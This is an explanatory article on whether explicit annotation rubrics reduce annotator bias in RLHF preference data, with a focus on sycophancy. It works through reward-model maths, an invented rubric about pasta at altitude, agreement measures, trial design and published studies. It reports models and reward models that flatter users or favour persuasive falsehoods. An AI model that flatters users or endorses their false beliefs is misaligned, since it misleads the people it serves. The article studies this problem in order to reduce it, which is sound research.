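# Do Explicit Rubrics Reduce Annotator Bias in RLHF? Guideline Specificity and the Quality of Preference Labels

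## What annotators are asked to do, and what a rubric adds

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's opinions of its answers. An annotator, a person a developer pays or recruits to label data, reads a prompt with two or more candidate answers and records which is better, producing a preference label. A second model learns from many of these labels to predict which answer people would choose, and developers then use those predictions to train the language model. Developers collect choices because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as the statistical overview *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out.

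Annotators bring their habits to these choices and may, for example, favour long answers or answers that take the user's side. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement, and Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) raised the possibility that human preference judgements are partly responsible for it. One easy remedy is to change the guideline, which is everything annotators read about how to judge. The guideline can include a rubric, a part that states explicit criteria, and the rubric can name the bias as a fault. Whether people then choose differently is an empirical question.

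### From one choice to a model's behaviour

The best-known description of the process is in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. The contractors first wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The contractors then ranked the model's outputs on prompts from a second set of 33,000.

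In an invented comparison of this kind, a user planning a camping trip writes that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains and asks how much cooking time to take off for pasta at 3,000 metres. The premise is false. Water boils at about 90 °C at that altitude, so pasta takes longer. The model produces two answers. Answer A congratulates the user and suggests taking off two minutes, while answer B corrects the premise and suggests adding a few. The annotator, who may be tired or unsure of the physics, likes A's tone and chooses it.

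That click becomes training data for the reward model, which takes in a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and outputs a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the annotator chose, $y_l$ is the one that lost, and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability. Equal scores mean a predicted 50% chance that the annotator picks either answer; a gap of one point means about 73%. The earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used the same idea with pairs of summaries. Ouyang and colleagues speeded up collection by showing each annotator between four and nine outputs to rank, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs, so one person's taste can enter the data 36 times from a single prompt.

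A single choice of answer A has very little effect on the reward model. But suppose annotators pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time across many similar prompts, and the answers differ in no other way. The loss is then lowest when the reward model scores the agreeing answer ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.405 points, higher than the correcting one. The 40% of choices that favor correction reduce this gap but don't eliminate it.

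In the reinforcement learning stage, the language model answers new prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT, none with human labels), the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty with coefficient β keeps the model close to its starting point. The ideal solution to an objective of this form multiplies the odds of one answer over another by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference between their scores. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, so a gap of 0.405, which corresponds to a 60 to 40 lean among annotators, would multiply the odds in favour of agreement by roughly 600 million. Real training stops far short of that optimum, and real reward models are noisier, but the arithmetic gives a reason to worry that training could amplify a mild bias among annotators.

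The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two complications. A pairwise choice may not show how strongly the annotator felt, so a slight preference for A's tone can count as much as a firm belief that B is correct. Developers also usually keep updating the preference data and reward models rather than running the pipeline once, so a better guideline can still help late in a project.

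### Why more annotators do not help

Some wrong labels are random errors, such as misreading a line or clicking the wrong button, which are equally likely to favour either kind of answer. If five people label the same pair and each independently errs 20% of the time, their majority is wrong about 6% of the time. A bias is an error that tends to favour one kind of answer. If each of the five has a 60% chance of picking the agreeing answer to the pasta question, the majority picks it 68% of the time, and hiring more people with the same leaning raises that figure.

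Annotators who share a bias also tend to agree with one another, so high agreement is not evidence against a shared bias. Training a reward model on their labels does not expose the bias either. Ouyang and colleagues split their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the held-out group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for annotators whose labels they had trained on. Most of what a reward model learns therefore seems to be common to the annotators. Ouyang and colleagues reasonably read this as a good sign for generalisation, but the result would look the same if part of what the annotators shared were a weakness for flattery.

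### The remedy, and a specimen

The remedy is meant to shift all annotators at once by changing the written standard. The full version has four parts: a name and definition for the fault, positive worked examples (cases with the right choice and the reason for it), negative examples that show the fault, and a priority rule for which criterion decides when two conflict. An entry for sycophancy might look like this.

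> **Sycophancy** (an invented rubric entry)
>
> *Definition.* An answer is sycophantic if it endorses the user's belief, or praises the user, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Politeness, encouragement and agreeing with a user who is right are not sycophancy.
>
> *Negative example.* The user believes that water boils at a higher temperature in the mountains and asks how much cooking time to take off for pasta at 3,000 metres. The answer reads: "Smart thinking! Hotter water means faster pasta, so take about two minutes off." Do not choose this over an accurate answer. It is pleasant, but it accepts a false premise and will leave the pasta undercooked.
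>
> *Positive example.* The same user gets this answer to the same question: "It goes the other way, I'm afraid. Water boils at about 90 °C at that height, so add a few minutes and taste as you go." Choose this one. It corrects the premise without scolding and gives the user what they need.
>
> *Contrast case (also a positive example).* Another user believes that water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains and asks whether to allow extra time. One answer reads: "Yes, exactly. Allow a few extra minutes." The other reads: "I'd question that. Altitude makes no real difference, so follow the packet." Choose the answer that agrees, because the user is right.
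>
> *Priority rule.* Choose the more accurate answer, even if the other is kinder. If they are equally accurate, choose the warmer one.

The definition draws partly on Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), who propose in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* that an answer is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions. The user must have given a cue, such as a stated belief; the answer must shift towards that cue; and the shift must compromise what they call epistemic integrity, for instance by weakening factual grounding or omitting a correction that the user needed. The agreeing answer in the negative example meets all three conditions. The answer in the contrast case also aligns with a cue, but it does not compromise epistemic integrity, so the label does not apply. Li and colleagues state explicitly that warmth, empathy and genuine agreement do not count as sycophancy on their own.

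A hurried guideline writer would leave out the contrast case, which is risky. An annotator who has seen only the first two examples could reasonably conclude that the contradicting answer is always the safe choice, and overcorrect by penalising acceptable answers that resemble the fault. Without the positive example, annotators might think the project wants bluntness. The priority rule matters only when the criteria conflict, but that is when a liking for warmth does damage, because an annotator can recognise flattery and still decide that the nicer answer is better on balance.

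Existing annotation guidelines already contain parts of a rubric. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues printed define "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless", with examples under each. In one example, a user asks why Hillary Clinton went to jail, and the answer should reject the premise without hedging. For most tasks, the instructions rank truthfulness and harmlessness above helpfulness, with an exception for answers that are much more helpful and only slightly less truthful in low-stakes tasks. (These instructions governed the final evaluations. For the training labels, OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness first.) The printed excerpt doesn't mention sycophancy, so an annotator would have to work out that accepting the premise of the jail question and flattering a bad business plan are the same kind of failure. *Beacon* (2025), a sycophancy benchmark, comes closer to naming it. Before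 starting, its annotators were briefed on a list of failure modes, reviewed sample annotations that contrasted principled with sycophantic reasoning, and received feedback on pilot tasks.

### Three things that go by the name of rubric

In the example, the rubric guides the annotator's choice between A and B. The annotator reads it, may or may not keep it in mind, and returns a single label, and nobody records which criterion decided the choice.

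Elsewhere a rubric is a checklist that someone scores. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the resulting reward as a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

where $c_k$ is a criterion, $s$ the answer's score on it and $w_k$ its weight. Here the weights have to do the work of the priority rule, and they do it differently. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 3 and four matters of tone and presentation have a weight of 1 each. A false answer that is charming in all four respects totals 4 and beats a true but curt answer at 3. "Accuracy before warmth" as a rule for choosing allows no such trade.

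A checklist can also be scored without adding up its items. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how well models help people look for information, gave its annotators a list of sycophantic patterns, among them empty flattery, uncritical acceptance of a dubious premise, and presenting only confirming evidence. An answer with even one clear instance of any pattern scores 0. The annotator scores each answer by itself, without having to decide whether a flattering answer is better than a dull one.

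The third use is as a prompt for a language model judge. In *PReMISE* (2026), the judge receives a numbered list of criteria and two answers, and returns one verdict, A or B. The prompt gives no priority rule and leaves the model to weigh whichever criteria matter for the case. *FIGS* (2026) uses a far more elaborate prompt for sycophancy in multi-turn conversations. The judge assigns a score in one pass and tags the mechanism in a second, such as reversing a position under pressure when the user has offered no new reasons. The full prompt includes 18 worked examples and an order for applying the rules.

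Evidence about checklists or judge models is only indirect evidence about how guidance affects people choosing between responses. A checklist requires an answer on every item, which guidance does not. A judge prompt can look almost identical to an annotator's guideline, but a person may skim part of the guideline or forget it by the afternoon. A judge model may also bring biases of its own, a risk that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes for AI feedback generally.

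### Whose standard the annotator applies

One objection to the whole project of reducing annotator bias is that RLHF is meant to learn what people prefer, so if they prefer answer A, it is unclear in what sense that label is wrong.

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive from prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators report their own views, so the data work like a detailed survey. In prescriptive annotation, they apply one belief set out in the guideline, whether or not they share it. For hate speech, the descriptive prompt was "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" and the prescriptive prompt was "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" Röttger and colleagues consider either approach legitimate, depending on the purpose. They criticize datasets whose creators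 never choose between the two, because those datasets neither capture the range of people's views nor apply one view consistently.

Under a descriptive reading, an annotator who enjoys flattery and picks the flattering answer has made no mistake. The choice is accurate data about that annotator, and a rubric telling them to choose otherwise would distort the data. Calling the choice a bias requires a standard outside the annotator's own taste. Using a rubric to correct it is therefore prescriptive. Somebody has decided that accuracy outranks warmth, and the annotator's job is to apply that decision. The person who writes the rubric may have biases too, but others can read the written rule and dispute it, which Röttger and colleagues count among the advantages of the prescriptive approach.

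RLHF guidelines often sit between the two. The one that Ouyang and colleagues printed has definitions and a priority rule, but its guiding principle for borderline cases is to consider which output the annotator would rather receive from an assistant trying to help with the task. An annotator who likes agreement can apply that principle and still choose answer A. Röttger and colleagues note that no guideline, however prescriptive, covers every case, that annotators fill the gaps with personal judgement, and that implicit biases may persist even where the guidance is explicit.

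### The claim under test

A strong version of the case for explicit instructions came up in an online exchange among AI safety researchers that began in 2023. They were discussing an experiment that reduced sycophancy in Llama 2, an open model from Meta, by adding a vector to its internal activations. One participant was impressed that this went beyond what Meta's training had achieved. Another replied that Meta had probably never tried to train obvious sycophancy away. Asked to explain, since RLHF seemed if anything to increase sycophancy, he guessed that a simple recipe would mostly remove it, at least as measured by the kind of test in that experiment: instruct labellers to avoid sycophancy, show them a few good and bad responses, and train on prompts where it is likely to appear. He argued that ordinary people can surely recognise obvious sycophancy, and that human feedback fails mainly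 where labellers cannot identify the bad output, even with help from an AI system. He conceded that the argument does not extend to subtle cases, which people might still miss.

The guess combines two claims, that a short instruction with a few examples changes what annotators choose, and that a model trained on labels favouring the honest answer will learn to give it. A later experiment by participants in the exchange lends the second claim some support, since fine-tuning Llama 2 towards the non-sycophantic option brought measured sycophancy close to zero on their test set. The experiment does not test the first claim, because the researchers already knew which option was non-sycophantic and did not have to change any annotator's preference.

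That claim is plausible for the obvious cases, where a user states an opinion and the answer praises it. It is less plausible when an answer omits an inconvenient study or obscures a sound conclusion with reassurance. A rubric can name those faults, as *WildSEEK* and *FIGS* both do, but the annotator still has to notice that something is missing. Even the pasta question is obvious only to someone who knows which way the boiling point moves. An annotator who doesn't know can fully accept "accuracy before warmth", apply it in good faith, and still choose answer A.

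## How to measure whether a rubric changed the labels

A developer who adds a rubric will probably check first whether annotators agree with one another more than before, because that requires only two labels on the same pair. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test set for reward models that handle images as well as text, reports higher agreement after improvements to its annotation instructions. Annotators agreed unanimously on whether an answer was correct 75% of the time, up from 61%, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Those gains could reflect better judgement, or instructions that taught everybody the same mistake.

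### Agreement and chance

Percentage agreement is the share of jointly labelled pairs on which two annotators gave the same label. Suppose two annotators label 100 pairs, each with one answer that agrees with the user and one that corrects the user. Both choose the agreeing answer on 70 pairs, both choose the correcting answer on 10, and they split on the other 20, ten each way. They agree on 80%. But each of them chose the agreeing answer 80 times, and two people who did that at random, without reading a word, would still match on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures, gives the usual correction, Cohen's kappa:

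$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.80 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.375$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha compares observed with expected disagreement and allows for missing labels, which is useful in large projects because few annotators label every item.

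Kappa can be much lower than the raw agreement rate when nearly all labels fall in one category. In *VABench* (2026), a test of spatial skills in AI systems, the annotators agreed unanimously on 97.41% of episodes for one criterion, yet kappa was only 0.723. Gwet's AC1, an alternative that estimates chance agreement differently, would give the 100 pairs above a score of 0.71. Kappa also depends on how preference labels are coded. If the developer records "left" or "right" instead of "agreeing" or "correcting", and shuffles the positions, each annotator picks left about half the time. Expected agreement then falls to 50% and kappa rises to 0.6 for the same choices. To interpret a report that a rubric raised kappa, readers therefore need to know which coefficient and coding were used, and that the mix of pairs stayed the same.

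Annotators also disagree with themselves. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want assistants to use memories of them, had ten participants repeat their own comparisons after three days with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, but in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. Someone with an independent 80% chance of picking their favoured answer each time would match themselves 68% of the time. Worked examples might make such a person more consistent, but most of this inconsistency is random error, whereas a rubric about sycophancy is meant to reduce a systematic bias.

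### Agreement is not validity

Validity is how well the labels track the quality they are meant to measure. James warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. For example, annotators told to always choose the answer that contradicts the user would agree almost unanimously, but their labels would be a very poor measure of answer quality.

The same gap appears without any guideline. In the earlier example, five independent annotators each had a 60% chance of picking the flawed answer, and their majority picked it 68% of the time. Any two of them match on 52% of pairs, which is low enough to make a developer suspicious. If each annotator's chance of picking the flawed answer rises to 90%, any two match on 82% of pairs, and the majority is wrong 99% of the time. Annotators who pick the flawed answer only 10% of the time also match on 82%. A rubric that cut the chance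 of picking the flawed answer from 90% to 50% would greatly improve the labels but reduce agreement from 82% to 50%.

To measure validity, researchers need an answer key from outside the annotator pool. For the pasta question, they can use physics. For other questions, experts can judge the pairs, or researchers can write two versions of an answer and put a known fault in one. Matters of taste have no such key, so a "wrong" label can only mean one that departs from the guideline.

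### A model of the choice

With a key in hand, a simple model separates an annotator's judgement from an annotator's bias:

$$P(\text{A chosen}) = \sigma\big(a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta f\big)$$

σ is the logistic function, as in the reward model's training loss. Δ*q* is how much better answer A is than answer B, and Δ*f* is how much more of the suspect feature A has, such as agreement with the user or extra length. The weight *a* measures how strongly quality affects the choice, and *b* measures how strongly the feature affects it when quality is equal. A rubric's effect is the change it makes to *a* and *b*.

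In this example, *a* = 1 throughout. When a flawed answer that agrees with the user competes with a sound correction, Δ*q* = −1 and Δ*f* = +1. With *b* = 1 the two terms cancel, and annotators choose the flawed answer half the time. If a rubric lowers *b* to 0.4, they choose it 35% of the time, so they make fewer errors in this case. But they make more errors when the user is right, as in the contrast case of the specimen rubric. The agreeing answer is then also the better one (Δ*q* = +1, Δ*f* = +1), and the same rubric lowers the rate at which annotators choose it from 88% to 80%.

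| Weight on agreement (*b*) | Annotators choose a flawed agreeing answer | Annotators choose a correct agreeing answer | Accuracy on an even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 88% | 69% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 80% | 72% |
| 0 | 27% | 73% | 73% |
| −0.4 | 20% | 65% | 72% |

Annotators at *b* = 0.4 still lean towards agreement, so the fall from 88% to 80% is not strictly overcorrection. It happens because the weaker bias gives them less undeserved help when the user is right. Overcorrection begins when *b* falls below zero and annotators penalize answers for agreeing. The last row of the table looks best if only flawed agreeing answers are counted. Decades ago, psychologists who trained raters to avoid named errors found a related loss of accuracy.

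The benefit also depends on how often users are wrong. Lowering *b* from 1 to 0.4 raises accuracy by about 15 percentage points when the user is wrong and reduces it by about 8 when the user is right. If users are wrong in fewer than about 35% of pairs, the labels become less accurate overall, though a developer may accept that if sycophantic errors do more harm than other errors.

Testing both kinds of pair also shows whether a rubric improved annotators' judgment of quality or weakened their preference for agreement. A rubric that left *b* at 1 and raised *a* to 1.6 would improve their judgment. It would also cut choices of the flawed answer to 35%, so flawed pairs alone cannot distinguish it from the rubric that only weakened the preference for agreement. But it would raise choices of the correct agreeing answer to 93%. With both kinds of pair, *a* is half the sum of the log-odds of accuracy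 on each kind, and *b* is half the difference (user right minus user wrong).

Carelessness shrinks *a* and *b* together, so the ratio *b*/*a* is often more informative than either weight alone. It measures how much quality an annotator will give up for one unit of agreement. A proper analysis would also let both weights vary from person to person and add a term for any habit of picking the left-hand answer. The model also assumes that the effects of quality and the feature add up. A strict priority rule would violate this assumption, because an annotator who puts accuracy before warmth considers warmth only when the answers are equally accurate.

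### A trial that could settle it

A good trial would include or omit the rubric's definition, worked examples, and priority rule independently, which gives eight versions of the guideline. Researchers would randomly assign each annotator to only one version, because reading a definition could affect later judgments made without it. They would replace omitted parts with neutral text of similar length to keep reading time similar. Every annotator would judge pairs where the user is wrong, pairs where the user is right, and some ordinary pairs to make the purpose less obvious, with the response order shuffled. The faults should range from blatant to subtle, because a rubric could easily help annotators catch gushing praise but not an omitted correction.

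This design is economical, because the effect of the definition comes from comparing all the annotators who saw it with all those who did not, and the same people serve again for the examples and the priority rule. To size one such contrast, suppose that annotators choose the flawed answer 50% of the time without the element and 35% of the time with it. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each side of the comparison needs

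$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.35 \times 0.65\big]}{(0.5 - 0.35)^2} \approx 167$$

independent judgements. Twenty judgements from one person are not independent, since someone who likes agreement will show it again and again. The Kish design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, allows for this, where *m* is the number of judgements per annotator and ρ the correlation between them. With *m* = 20 and ρ = 0.1 it equals 2.9, so 167 judgements become about 484, or 25 annotators. Asking for 100 judgements each would reduce that only to 19.

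Nobody knows the right ρ in advance, and at 0.2 the requirement is 41 annotators. The calculation also assumes a two-sided test, sides of equal size, annotators who do not influence one another, and pairs of similar difficulty. If everyone judges the same 20 pairs, the result may hold only for those pairs, so researchers should draw on a much larger pool. The calculation further assumes that each element works about equally well with or without the others. Seven annotators on each of the eight versions, 56 in all, would then give 28 on each side of every contrast. Testing whether elements depend on each other, such as whether examples work only alongside a definition, would take about four times as many people to detect an interaction of the same 15-point size.

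The fall from 88% to 80% on correct agreeing answers is harder to detect than the improvement. Detecting it takes about 326 independent judgements per side, or 48 annotators under the same assumptions. A trial just large enough to detect the improvement has only about an even chance of detecting the fall, so finding no significant loss in a trial of that size would be weak evidence that the rubric did no harm.

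Comparing labels before and after a rubric is introduced is cheaper but gives much weaker evidence. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of fifteen versions of a social chat model, describes a sharp rise in emoji use around versions 11 and 12. The developers changed both the annotation guidelines and the composition of the data for later versions, and emoji use returned to more moderate levels. The new guidelines may well have helped, but we can't tell how much without a group of annotators using the old guidelines at the same time.

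### How much change is enough

Trial results in percentage points do not tell a developer whether the model will end up less sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out the condition. For a prompt with a false premise, they consider mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the premise and the other corrects it. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds with which people prefer the endorsement:

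$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P(\text{agreeing answer preferred})}{P(\text{correcting answer preferred})}\right]$$

If the reward model can match people's choice probabilities exactly, it gives agreeing answers a higher average reward precisely when *B* is positive. Light training to maximize that reward then makes the language model more sycophantic if *B* is positive and less sycophantic if *B* is negative.

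In the choice model above, with a quality gap of one unit, *B* = *b* − *a*. The untreated annotators have both weights at 1, which puts them exactly on the boundary at *B* = 0, and the rubric that lowers *b* to 0.4 gives *B* = −0.6. A rubric can therefore make *B* negative without eliminating the preference for agreement, as long as it reduces the weight on agreement below the weight on quality. For annotators who can barely tell which answer is right, *a* may be so small that even a slight preference for agreement makes *B* positive.

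*B* is an average of log-odds, so it can give a different result from a simple count of choices. Suppose people choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time on nine pairs and 2% of the time on a tenth, where the agreement is absurd. They choose the agreeing answer 54% of the time overall, but *B* is slightly negative because the strong rejection on the tenth pair outweighs the mild preferences on the other nine. A trial meant to predict the effect of training should therefore collect several labels per pair and report the results pair by pair.

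Under heavier training, the averages are no longer enough to predict the direction of the shift, because a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high rewards can reverse it. Shapira and colleagues give a counterexample. The size of the shift also depends on how often the starting model produces each kind of answer, so training has little to amplify if the model almost never endorses the false premise.

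They then tested the later part of the chain on public reward models. Using factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, they added a user's mistaken belief to each prompt and generated 64 answers endorsing it and 64 correcting it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the reward model scored the endorsements higher on average. Next, they had a model produce several answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of candidates grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where endorsements had scored higher and fell on the others. This is good evidence that differences in reward affect behaviour, but weaker evidence about guidelines, because the experiment started from finished reward models and did not vary the instructions used to produce their labels. The theory connecting labels to reward also assumes unlimited data and ideal optimisation.

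Shapira and colleagues doubt that developers can often remove human bias at the source, and propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward on false-premise prompts. This requires an automatic detector that can tell a neutral answer from one that softly endorses the premise, and an annotator with a rubric faces much the same difficulty. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that bias is worse when annotators label answers to their own prompts, because people like to see their own beliefs confirmed. They did not test this, but a trial could. A rubric that works on other people's prompts may work less well on prompts the annotator wrote.

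### Bias from shared working conditions

*a* and *b* may vary with an annotator's state as well as between annotators. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material, or other sustained strain, could lead annotators to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. The paper offers this as a hypothesis, with an audit plan but no data from annotators. The evidence of strain it cites comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling.

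If a fraction *f* of the labels comes from people under strain, and strain shifts their choices by δ, the overall preference shifts by *f*δ. With *f* = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a preference that would have been 50% becomes 53%, and a reward model that fits it exactly scores the favoured answer 0.12 points higher. Agreement between two independently drawn labels rises only from 50% to 50.2%, which is too small a change for any quality check to detect. Held-out labels from the same workforce would not reveal the shift either. James adds that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements, which may inflate agreement.

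Shared conditions also make a dataset less informative than it looks. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk apply the Kish formula to groups of workers, with one label per worker. For 1,000 annotators in clusters of 200 and a within-cluster correlation of 0.1, the effective number of independent annotators is about 48. They chose that correlation for illustration and note that nobody has directly measured it among RLHF annotators. The correlation changes the precision of an estimate but not the average shift, so labels from completely independent workers would still contain any bias their conditions had caused.

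Randomising the guideline within each site and shift helps separate the effect of the rubric from the effect of working conditions. If the new guideline goes to one contractor and the old one to another, or if the new one arrives in a quieter month, the comparison mixes the two effects. The audit plan includes checking whether preferences drift with time on task, prompt topic and changes to the rubric. Recording timestamps and annotator identities makes most of these checks possible.

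### Did the annotators use the rubric?

Annotators given a rubric may choose differently because they applied it, or because any extra text made them slow down. They may also have ignored it and chosen well anyway. The labels alone are not enough to tell which happened. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino et al., 2024) proposes a direct check in which annotators record the guideline clause that applies to each item and never see the final categories. Researchers then convert the clauses to labels by a fixed rule.

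One study tried this on 200 sentences from news articles, using a guideline with 12 criteria for sorting them into subjective and objective. Two annotators labelled the sentences in the ordinary way, and two others recorded which clause of the guideline applied. Agreement on the labels was broadly similar, with alphas of 0.54 and 0.62 on the two batches for the ordinary pair and 0.46 and 0.58 for the other pair. Agreement on the clauses was much lower, at 0.29 and 0.39. The annotators cited different clauses in 115 cases, and their labels still matched in 66 of them, so they often reached the same label for different reasons. The ordinary pair reported relying more on their own criteria as the study went on and consulting the guideline mainly for hard sentences.

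With two people per method, this is closer to a demonstration than a measurement. It was also slow, taking about 150 minutes instead of 60 for a batch of 100 sentences. Ruggeri and colleagues also warn against asking for the label and the clause together, because an annotator can choose the label first and then find a clause to justify it.

Preference labels make that shortcut hard to avoid. An annotator who marks answer A as "accepts a false premise" knows the mark will count against A, even though the phrase doesn't compare the two answers. One workable version would have annotators mark which clauses apply to each answer separately, and researchers apply the priority rule afterwards. But this turns the rubric into a checklist, which may change the judgements it was supposed to monitor. It probably belongs in a separate arm of the trial, or on a random sample of pairs after the main choices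 are complete.

### Whether agreement makes better reward models

Even if agreement is a poor measure of bias, raising it might still improve the reward model. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a range of agreement levels works better than the highest agreement alone. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four reward models, each on 2,000 comparisons of summaries. One set had the highest available agreement, one had the lowest, one covered a range of levels, and one was a random sample. The model trained on the range of levels predicted held-out choices best, and the model trained on the lowest-agreement data was clearly the worst.

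Their explanation is that annotators agree most when one summary is obviously better, and a model trained only on obvious cases may learn superficial cues. That is plausible, but when they compared the models' scores with expert ratings of other summaries, the high-agreement model did much better on factual consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.75 against 0.35 for the model trained on the spread. The model trained on the spread did better on coherence and relevance. For a developer whose main worry is that annotators reward pleasant falsehoods, the result on factual consistency may matter more than overall accuracy.

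*CharacterFlywheel* treated image generation as a subjective task, so it had several people review each case and kept only the data with high consensus. If Gooding and Mansoor are right, this filter risks discarding harder comparisons that a reward model could learn from. *ResponseRank* (2025) instead uses disagreement, treating the degree of consensus as a sign of how strongly people prefer an answer. This can add information that a bare choice lacks, but if annotators share a liking for flattery, the method will treat their consensus as a strong preference for it.

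Some projects use agreement between reward models to repair labels. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used two reward models to decide which existing labels to keep and which to reverse, then asked people to check the results. They agreed with 86% of the kept labels and 92% of the reversed ones, compared with 69% and 57% when one older reward model did the filtering. The method appears to work well for catching labels that contradict human judgement, but the checkers would miss a bias they share with the original annotators.

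## What existing preference data show about annotator bias

Developers have published many preference labels, so researchers can look for shared habits among annotators without running a trial. But any such habit has at least two possible explanations. The annotators may have a bias that would persist under clear instructions, or a loose guideline may have left them to decide a question for themselves. A rubric is more likely to correct a habit caused by a loose guideline than one caused by bias, so it matters which kind a study has found.

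### A lean towards agreement

In the best-known analysis, from 2023, Anthropic used 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of its public preference dataset. It had largely let the annotators decide what "helpful" meant. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression then estimated how much each feature affected the human choice when the others were equal. The regression is the choice model from the previous section with 23 weights instead of two.

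The regression predicted held-out choices with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Individual features changed the probability of a choice by up to about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, although an authoritative tone sometimes had a larger effect. Annotators also favored truthful responses. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a regression weight of ln(0.56/0.44), or about 0.24, which is a small effect, though training can amplify small effects.

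Some of the measured preference for agreement may not be bias. GPT-4 judged which answer agreed better with the preferences, biases and beliefs that the user had stated or implied. An answer that gives a vegetarian a recipe without meat does well on this measure, and so does one that confirms a true belief. The regression controls for truthfulness, but only as GPT-4 judged it. If agreeing answers were also better in ways GPT-4 missed, the regression would attribute some of the preference for them to agreement. The rest could come from annotators who enjoyed agreement or who thought a helpful assistant should go along with the user, an interpretation that a loose guideline allowed.

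Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of agreeableness in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They generated 100 questions that express an opinion, for example that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. GPT-4o rewrote an answer to each question so that it validated the user's view and mirrored the user's wording, then rewrote the result to remove the agreeable language. Both answers in a pair were therefore rewrites and differed mainly in agreeableness. Three annotators from Prolific, a recruitment platform, judged each pair, and the majority chose the agreeable version about half the time.

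An even split would be reassuring if annotators were choosing the agreeable answer only where it deserved to win. But then they should have agreed with one another about which pairs those were, and they mostly didn't. The published agreement rate implies that all three made the same choice on only about 22% of the 85 usable pairs. Three people picking between two answers at random would do so 25% of the time. (The comparison is rough, because annotators could also declare a tie.)

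These annotators also had a loose guideline. They had to pay close attention to content and formatting and justify their choices, but they had no definition of a better answer. Questions about modern art also have no single correct answer. Under the specimen rubric shown earlier, annotators would choose the warmer of two equally accurate answers, so choosing the agreeable one here isn't necessarily a mistake. With 85 pairs, the margin of error is about 11 points, which doesn't rule out a preference as large as the one in Anthropic's data.

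### When the agreeing answer is false

Pairs with a factual answer give a better test. In a separate experiment, Anthropic collected 266 misconceptions, about half of them from a test of common falsehoods and a podcast on health fads. GPT-4 generated the rest, and a researcher checked them. For each misconception, a language model wrote one paragraph refuting it and, under instructions to deceive subtly, another supporting it. To make the test hard, the researchers used a reward model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts at the deceptive paragraph. Five crowdworkers judged each pair, which gave 1,330 comparisons. Their only instructions were to say which answer was better and not to check facts elsewhere.

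People usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The experiment's 95% and 45% figures describe the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 and are not human error rates. The model scored the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction, such as "I don't think that's right", 95% of the time, and above a full refutation on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. The 95% reflects more than a preference for agreement, because the falsehood was a full paragraph and the bare correction was a single sentence.

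The human errors seem to come more from ignorance than from a taste for flattery. The annotators were not the users who held the beliefs, so they had no view of their own to protect. One of the hardest misconceptions is that every non-constant polynomial has at least one real root. An annotator who can't think of a counterexample, such as *x*² + 1, has to judge by the writing, which was good in both responses. In the choice model, ignorance would mean a low weight on quality, *a*, but not necessarily a high weight on agreement, *b*. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no pairs in which the user was right.

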